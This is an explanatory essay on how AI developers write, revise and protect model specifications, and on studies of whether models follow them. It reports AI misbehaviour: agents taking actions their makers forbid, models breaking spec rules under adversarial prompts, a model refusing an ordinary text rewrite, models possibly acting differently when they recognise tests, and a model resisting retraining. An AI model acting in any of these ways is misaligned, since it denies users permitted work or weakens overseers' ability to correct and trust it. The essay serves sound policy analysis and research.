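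In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its 2023 constitution, a list of principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, with the much longer *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which credits several Claude models among its authors. The new constitution contains a few hard constraints, including one against giving meaningful help with a biological attack, but it mostly explains Anthropic's reasoning and relies on Claude's judgement. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude, according to *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues), whereas OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people.

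Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft had not yet used it in training.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | Microsoft's draft code |
|---|---|---|---|
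| Fixed for the model | Hard rules | A few hard constraints | Accept shutdown; fail a task rather than work around the rules |
| Flexible | Defaults that users or developers can change | Most behaviour, by judgement from principles | The whole draft is open to revision before use |
| Who amends it | OpenAI staff from several departments | Anthropic | Microsoft, which plans a revision to guide development from 2027 |

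None of the three companies is known to have given an outsider the power to block a change. Lawfare asked whether outside examiners would ever have real authority to amend Anthropic's constitution.

### The Model Spec's rules on politics

In the first Model Spec, from May 2024, the default was for models not to try to change anyone's mind. The second version, dated 12 February 2025, is the earliest in OpenAI's public archive (OpenAI) and put more weight on intellectual freedom. It allowed models to discuss controversial topics as long as they avoided concrete harm, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. It also prohibited using OpenAI's products to manipulate political views. OpenAI relied on this ban two months later, when it stopped tracking persuasion.

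The February version came three weeks after Trump returned to office and five weeks after Meta announced it would end professional fact-checking in the United States. The timing is consistent with political pressure, but no official is known to have asked OpenAI for the change.

OpenAI clarified its approach to contested topics in March 2026. The model should be objective by default, and a user can change this only with an explicit instruction, so that the model does not drift towards the user's views unasked. OpenAI also promised never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

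The October 2026 rewrite organised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also adjusted some defaults and removed most of its detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

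The notes on five updates between September 2025 and October 2026 mention no change to the rules on political manipulation or contested topics. The notes appear in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and in a copy kept by Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. They are summaries, so they could omit a change in wording. If the ban on manipulation did last, one reason may be that it places little burden on OpenAI. Unlike the old persuasion category, it does not require OpenAI to run a test or hold back a release.

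### Three ways to lose a rule

Suppose a specification requires a model to present both sides fairly on contested political questions. The developer could delete that sentence, or keep it while graders start to treat a settled question, such as who won an election, as contested. Or the text and its interpretation could stay the same while the model takes sides anyway.

Comparing versions of a specification shows what was deleted, but not why. OpenAI has updated the Model Spec at least six times since the first version, and not every removal was a loss. In August 2026 it cut outdated guidance for models that did not reason before answering. It had explained in March that older models needed advice to show their working on hard calculations, while newer ones learned this in training. Because OpenAI gave this reason months before the cut, there is good evidence that the removal was a correction.

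### How much room the text leaves

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where model specifications allow different readings. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. One asked for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs, with no caveats. Variants that leaned towards one value or the other brought the total to more than 410,000 requests, from which the researchers selected a varied set of 300,000.

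Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers then measured how widely the scores spread:

disagreement = the larger of the two values' standard deviations

The threshold for high disagreement was a standard deviation of 1.5, which is the result when six models score 5 on a value and the other six score 2. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

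To find out whether the text was at fault, Zhang and colleagues used three judge models to check the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. They took 1,000 requests from each of three groups and accepted the majority verdict.

| Requests | All five models passed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
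| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five models give very different answers and all of them violate the specification, there may be no answer that satisfies it. In some cases, researchers found that two rules conflicted directly, so a model broke a safety rule if it answered a risky question and broke the rule to assume good intentions if it refused.

The judges also disagreed with each other. On average, a pair of judges gave the same verdict on about 72% of answers. Since the judges flagged about 40% of answers overall, they would have agreed 52% of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the improvement over chance as a share of the maximum possible improvement. Here it is (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

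In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the refusal because the Spec lets a model push back politely when a request is against the user's interests, while Claude 4 Sonnet called it a violation because the Spec lets users transform their own text.

These requests were deliberately difficult, so everyday conversations should produce fewer conflicts. The study also compared different graders at one time, rather than the same grader at different times. But it shows how a rule's meaning could change without an edit. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers and OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%, so a developer that replaced one grader with the other would train its next model on a noticeably stricter or looser reading of the same text.

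Public opinion can also change how people interpret a specification. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Spec put no topic off limits. Zhang and colleagues point out that what people consider settled fact changes over time. A rule on election claims has the same weakness, because its effect depends on which claims the grader considers settled.

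Xie and colleagues argue that disagreement between models is only indirect evidence of a faulty specification, since it may come from differences in training or ability. They checked the Model Spec itself by dividing it into 405 rules, sorting related rules of equal rank into 32 groups, and having a language model search each group for a situation in which no answer could satisfy two rules at once. The model proposed 13 contradictions, and the researchers confirmed five.

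One of the five confirmed contradictions concerns a user who asks for comments on faulty code and wants only code in reply. Under a rule against unrequested changes, the model should leave the error alone, which conflicts with a rule that code should normally run. OpenAI responded positively to the findings and began discussing them internally. Five contradictions among 405 rules is a low number, though the method cannot find rules that are merely vague.

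### When the model does not follow the text

OpenAI tests its models with 596 prompts that cover the text-only parts of the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report that compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The prompts are mostly simple and everyday, and another OpenAI model grades the responses.

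Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, put models under more pressure by writing four requests for each rule, ranging from plain to adversarial. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's obligations (rules phrased with "must" rather than "should") in 58 of 160 tests, or 36%. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke Anthropic's obligations in none of 88 tests, and a Claude Sonnet model broke them in 3 of 87. But Anthropic's document seems easier to follow, because both Claude models broke about 19% of the obligations in OpenAI's.

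GPT-4o's 36% combines all three kinds of failure. The model was 16 months older than the version of the Spec in the test, so it had never been trained on some of the rules. On a comparable set of tests, GPT-4o broke 41.5% of the obligations, while GPT-5.5, which was newer than that version of the Spec, broke 31.7%. When Rhodes and Singer gave a sample of GPT-4o's answers to three different judges, the violation rate ranged from 22.5% to 42.5% depending on the judge. Rhodes and Singer also left out rules that they could test only by requesting prohibited content. Models tend to follow those rules best, so the true rates are probably lower.

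Models that act on a user's behalf can break their makers' rules too. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) tested 16 models in scenarios involving actions that their makers' usage policies forbid. The share of runs with a forbidden action ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3.

A developer's safety reports may not show whether a model follows its specification. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's report on it discusses how the model avoids destroying data, but includes no clear test of whether it stops to ask for approval when it should.

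### Five ways to protect a rule

The retirement cases suggest five protections that an author could build into a specification. Two of them, a legal duty and an outside veto, can stop a change. The other three, a stated condition for retirement, a public change log and an outside archive, can only expose a change, although a company that expects exposure may be less willing to make it.

A condition for retirement states in advance what would justify dropping the rule. OpenAI's ban on political campaigning once had something close to one, because the company tied the ban to learning how persuasive its tools were. OpenAI later replaced this with a reason that no test could satisfy. A more useful condition would name a test and a result, such as "Drop this ban if two yearly studies of at least 3,000 voters find the model no more persuasive than a printed leaflet." OpenAI could still have cancelled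 the studies, but everyone would have known that the condition was unmet. With a similar condition, YouTube would have had to publish figures in 2023 showing that its rule on election fraud claims was not reducing harm.

Change logs work when they are complete. OpenAI clearly disclosed the removal of persuasion in its log for the 2025 Preparedness Framework. But the new framework also stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Zhu found that 64% of material changes could not be identified from developers' explanations, which suggests that this was not unusual. Publishing the full text of every version is safer than publishing a summary. OpenAI does this for the Model Spec in a public repository, and said in February 2025 that it would no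 longer write a blog post about every update (OpenAI).

Legal duties have the best record in the cases. OpenAI put manipulation back on one of its lists because of European law, though without a threshold. But laws mostly regulate companies rather than the behaviour of models. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design systems that tell people they are talking to an AI. Rhodes and Singer extracted 1,003 obligations from 11 documents and asked whether an AI model could obey or break each one in a single response. It could for 68% of the obligations in the two companies' specifications, but for only 32% of those in laws on AI transparency.

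Laws can also end, as California's deepfake rules did when a court struck them down within a year. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would turn several state AI laws, including California's, into national ones, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A federal duty would cover more developers, but Congress could then weaken it for the whole country at once.

Outside archives preserve evidence that a company might delete or fail to keep. Without one, Duong could not have shown that YouTube's rule on past elections had once named the United States and Germany. But archivists have to watch the right file. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to company policies, tracks the web page announcing OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, where it found only formatting changes in September 2026. The framework itself is a separate PDF, which OpenAI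 could revise without changing the page. The service also found in August that OpenAI had replaced the Preparedness Framework with newer material among the documents featured on its main safety page (ConductAtlas), which made the framework harder to find but did not change any rule.

No company in the eight retirements faced a veto from outside its management, so we cannot tell from these cases how well one works. Meta's Oversight Board comes closest, but Meta did not consult it before ending fact-checking, and the Board could only advise on the later expansion of user notes. A veto would be most useful when managers want to weaken a rule to please someone powerful, so whoever holds it must be independent of that person. A government agency would be a poor choice in the United States, where the White House has told NIST which subjects to remove from its guidance.

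### How OpenAI's amendment procedure compares

OpenAI describes how it changes its Frontier Governance Framework in section 7 of that document. Suppose an executive wants to remove harmful manipulation from the framework. The change would go through these steps:

1. An authorised person or body proposes it. The list includes the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership.
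2. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and decides which updates the framework needs.
3. OpenAI presents the change, if it is "material", to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight".
4. OpenAI publishes the change and its justification in a log within 30 days of the update.

The title of this part of section 7 mentions an "approval process", but the text does not specify who approves a change. The two boards receive the change and could presumably object, but the procedure gives them no explicit veto. They are also part of OpenAI's corporate structure, although separate from the executives who would propose the change.

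The legal duty is the strongest protection in this example. OpenAI signed the EU code, which requires it to assess manipulation, so the deletion would put the company in breach unless it withdrew from the code and showed another way to comply with the AI Act. The change log would also help, but readers would see the justification only after the decision, possibly a month later, and they would have no stated condition for retirement to compare it with. OpenAI also does not define "material", so smaller changes may never appear in the log. The procedure does not mention outside archiving.

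OpenAI also has to assess the whole framework at least once a year. The assessment covers changes in law, technology and industry practice, and the company draws up a repair plan if it finds that it has not followed the EU code. This should catch some cases where the text is unchanged but staff have stopped applying it.

The procedure offers much less protection against subtler changes. OpenAI has set no risk tiers for manipulation and relies on monitoring after release. It could halve the number of investigators who look for influence operations without changing the framework's text, so section 7 would not apply. An amendment procedure therefore protects specific rules better than vague ones.

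### The case against fixed rules

A bad rule can last. Anthropic's 2024 ban on campaigning stopped a charity from getting help with a letter to a senator, and a veto over changes might have kept the ban in force for years. If OpenAI had frozen its Model Spec, the document would still contain five known contradictions and advice that models no longer need. Authors also cannot foresee what future models will do. OpenAI had to add rules for agents that act in the world, and later a section on users under 18.

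Any protection that blocks bad changes will block some good ones. Suppose managers propose ten deletions, of which six would fix mistakes and four would give in to pressure. A cautious outside body might stop three of the four bad deletions and two of the six good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the rule. Keeping an unnecessary ban on campaign speeches wastes some customers' time, while wrongly dropping a ban on help with biological weapons could lead to many deaths. This supports strong protection for a short list of severe harms and easier revision for everything else. OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications roughly follow this arrangement in how they bind the model, but not in how they bind the companies.

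One reply to the objection is that the procedure for changing rules can stay stable while the rules change. OpenAI makes a version of this argument by comparing the Model Spec to a constitution that courts interpret and legislators amend. It argues that publishing rules restrains change because any change has to be explicit. It wants the Spec to be revisable without becoming "an unstable moving target".

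This reply is mostly right, but a company can follow a good procedure and still drop an important promise, as Anthropic did when it published a long defence of removing its unilateral commitment to pause. The people who control the rules also often control the procedure for changing them. Section 7 is part of the framework it governs, so OpenAI could use it to rewrite that same section. A procedure is more stable if somebody else has to agree before it changes.

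A developer could also make it harder to weaken a rule than to strengthen one. It might let staff add a safeguard at once but require a public notice period of, say, 60 days before removing one. Someone would still have to decide whether each edit strengthened or weakened the rule. Zhu's study found edits that tightened a commitment in one respect and loosened it in another, so a sensible default would be to require notice for mixed changes too.

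### Where the comparison with content rules breaks down

A content rule sets what users may post and what moderators should remove. When YouTube stopped applying its rule on the 2020 election, reviewers could immediately leave up videos the rule had prohibited. But a specification shapes a model's tendencies, which remain after the text changes. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it available to developers at the time, so products could keep using a model that predated several versions of the Spec. A company cannot recall a downloadable model. Because older models can stay in use, the public may remain protected for a while after a company deletes a good rule, but corrections also take longer to have an effect.

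A platform can usually find out whether its moderators have understood a rule by asking them and checking their decisions. A model's own account of its rules is weaker evidence than a moderator's. OpenAI warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. GovAI notes that testing may also become less reliable if models get better at recognising tests. A model can therefore stop following a rule without anyone at the company deciding to stop enforcing it.

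A specification also has to cover how the model responds to changes in its rules. YouTube could change its guidelines whether or not its users welcomed the change, but a model that held firmly to its current rules might resist retraining, even retraining meant to fix a mistake. Microsoft's draft therefore requires models to accept shutdown, and OpenAI wants its models to remain under human oversight. A model trained this way will probably also accept a change its developer makes under political pressure. Protection against such changes has to come from people who can restrain the developer, because the model is supposed to accept the changes.
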